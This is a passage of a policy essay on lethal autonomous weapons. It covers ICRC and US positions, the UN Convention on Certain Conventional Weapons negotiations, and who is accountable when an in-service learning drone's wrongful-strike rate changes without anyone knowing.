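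The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to go further than national reviews. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning those that target people, and limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of use for the rest.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would probably cover a drone that kept changing its own criteria for targets while in service. It is less clear how the ban would apply to a weapon with a frozen model and a known error rate. Such a weapon's average results may be predictable even though nobody can foresee which truck it will mistake for a launcher. The answer would depend largely on what "sufficiently" predictable means, and states would have to agree on what evidence meets that standard.

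The US government does not support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It argued in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. It has preferred non-binding commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on responsible military AI that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban.

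States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. States asked the group to formulate elements of an international instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The group is to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. Russia and the United States have resisted binding rules.

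The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Limits on time and area may be the easiest to agree on, since the Pentagon already requires them of its own weapons. Armies that want drones to work under jamming would find it much harder to accept a duty to keep every weapon within reach of a stop command. Even a non-binding text could help if it set a common standard for when a changed weapon needs another review, because states could then ask each other whether they meet it.

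### Who answers for behaviour nobody foresaw

Governments that oppose new rules can point out that people are already responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Under the US directive, those who authorise, direct or operate such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The commander decides to launch, and cannot shift the blame to the software. A state is also responsible for violations by its armed forces, whether a soldier or a machine selected the target.

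Critics reply that formal responsibility may not lead to anyone being held to account. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who had good reason to expect a drone to attack launchers, and learns afterwards that it attacked a school bus, may have committed no crime. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to concerns including accountability. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes the rules as "contested and incomplete" and considers oversight throughout a weapon's life as one remedy.

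A wrongful strike may be unforeseeable because nobody could predict that particular strike, or because nobody could expect any strike of that kind, and the two cases have different consequences. Suppose an army knows that its drones make a wrongful strike on average once in 1,000 missions. Nobody can predict which mission it will be, but the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent missions is about 63 per cent, and in 10,000 missions the army should expect about ten. Those who approved the drone foresaw and accepted that such strikes would cause some deaths, so they can be asked to justify that decision even if no single strike was a crime.

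The gap is real when the rate changes without anyone knowing. If learning in service raises the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 20, the commander who launches the next drone is relying on an outdated figure. The fault may then lie with the people who let the weapon keep learning without checking it, but each of them may have seen only part of the problem. For example, developers may have retrained the model, testers may have compared it with the previous version, and an official may have decided that it was similar enough.

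Without a clear record of those decisions, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the weapon, as with the recommended reprimand for the Patriot tactical director. Requiring approvals to expire, and a named official to sign each new one, makes it easier to trace responsibility to more senior people. It establishes who accepted the risk and what they knew at the time, though it does not create criminal liability.

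The claim that commanders are already responsible is therefore strongest when a weapon behaves as its reviewers described. For example, if reviewers approved a drone only for woodland, a commander who sends it into a town has no excuse. The claim is much weaker when the weapon has changed since the review, because the commander may have had no way to know about the change. States could narrow this gap in responsibility by forbidding the use of unreviewed versions. A commander who launched one anyway would then have broken a clear rule, even if nobody could have predicted what the weapon did next.
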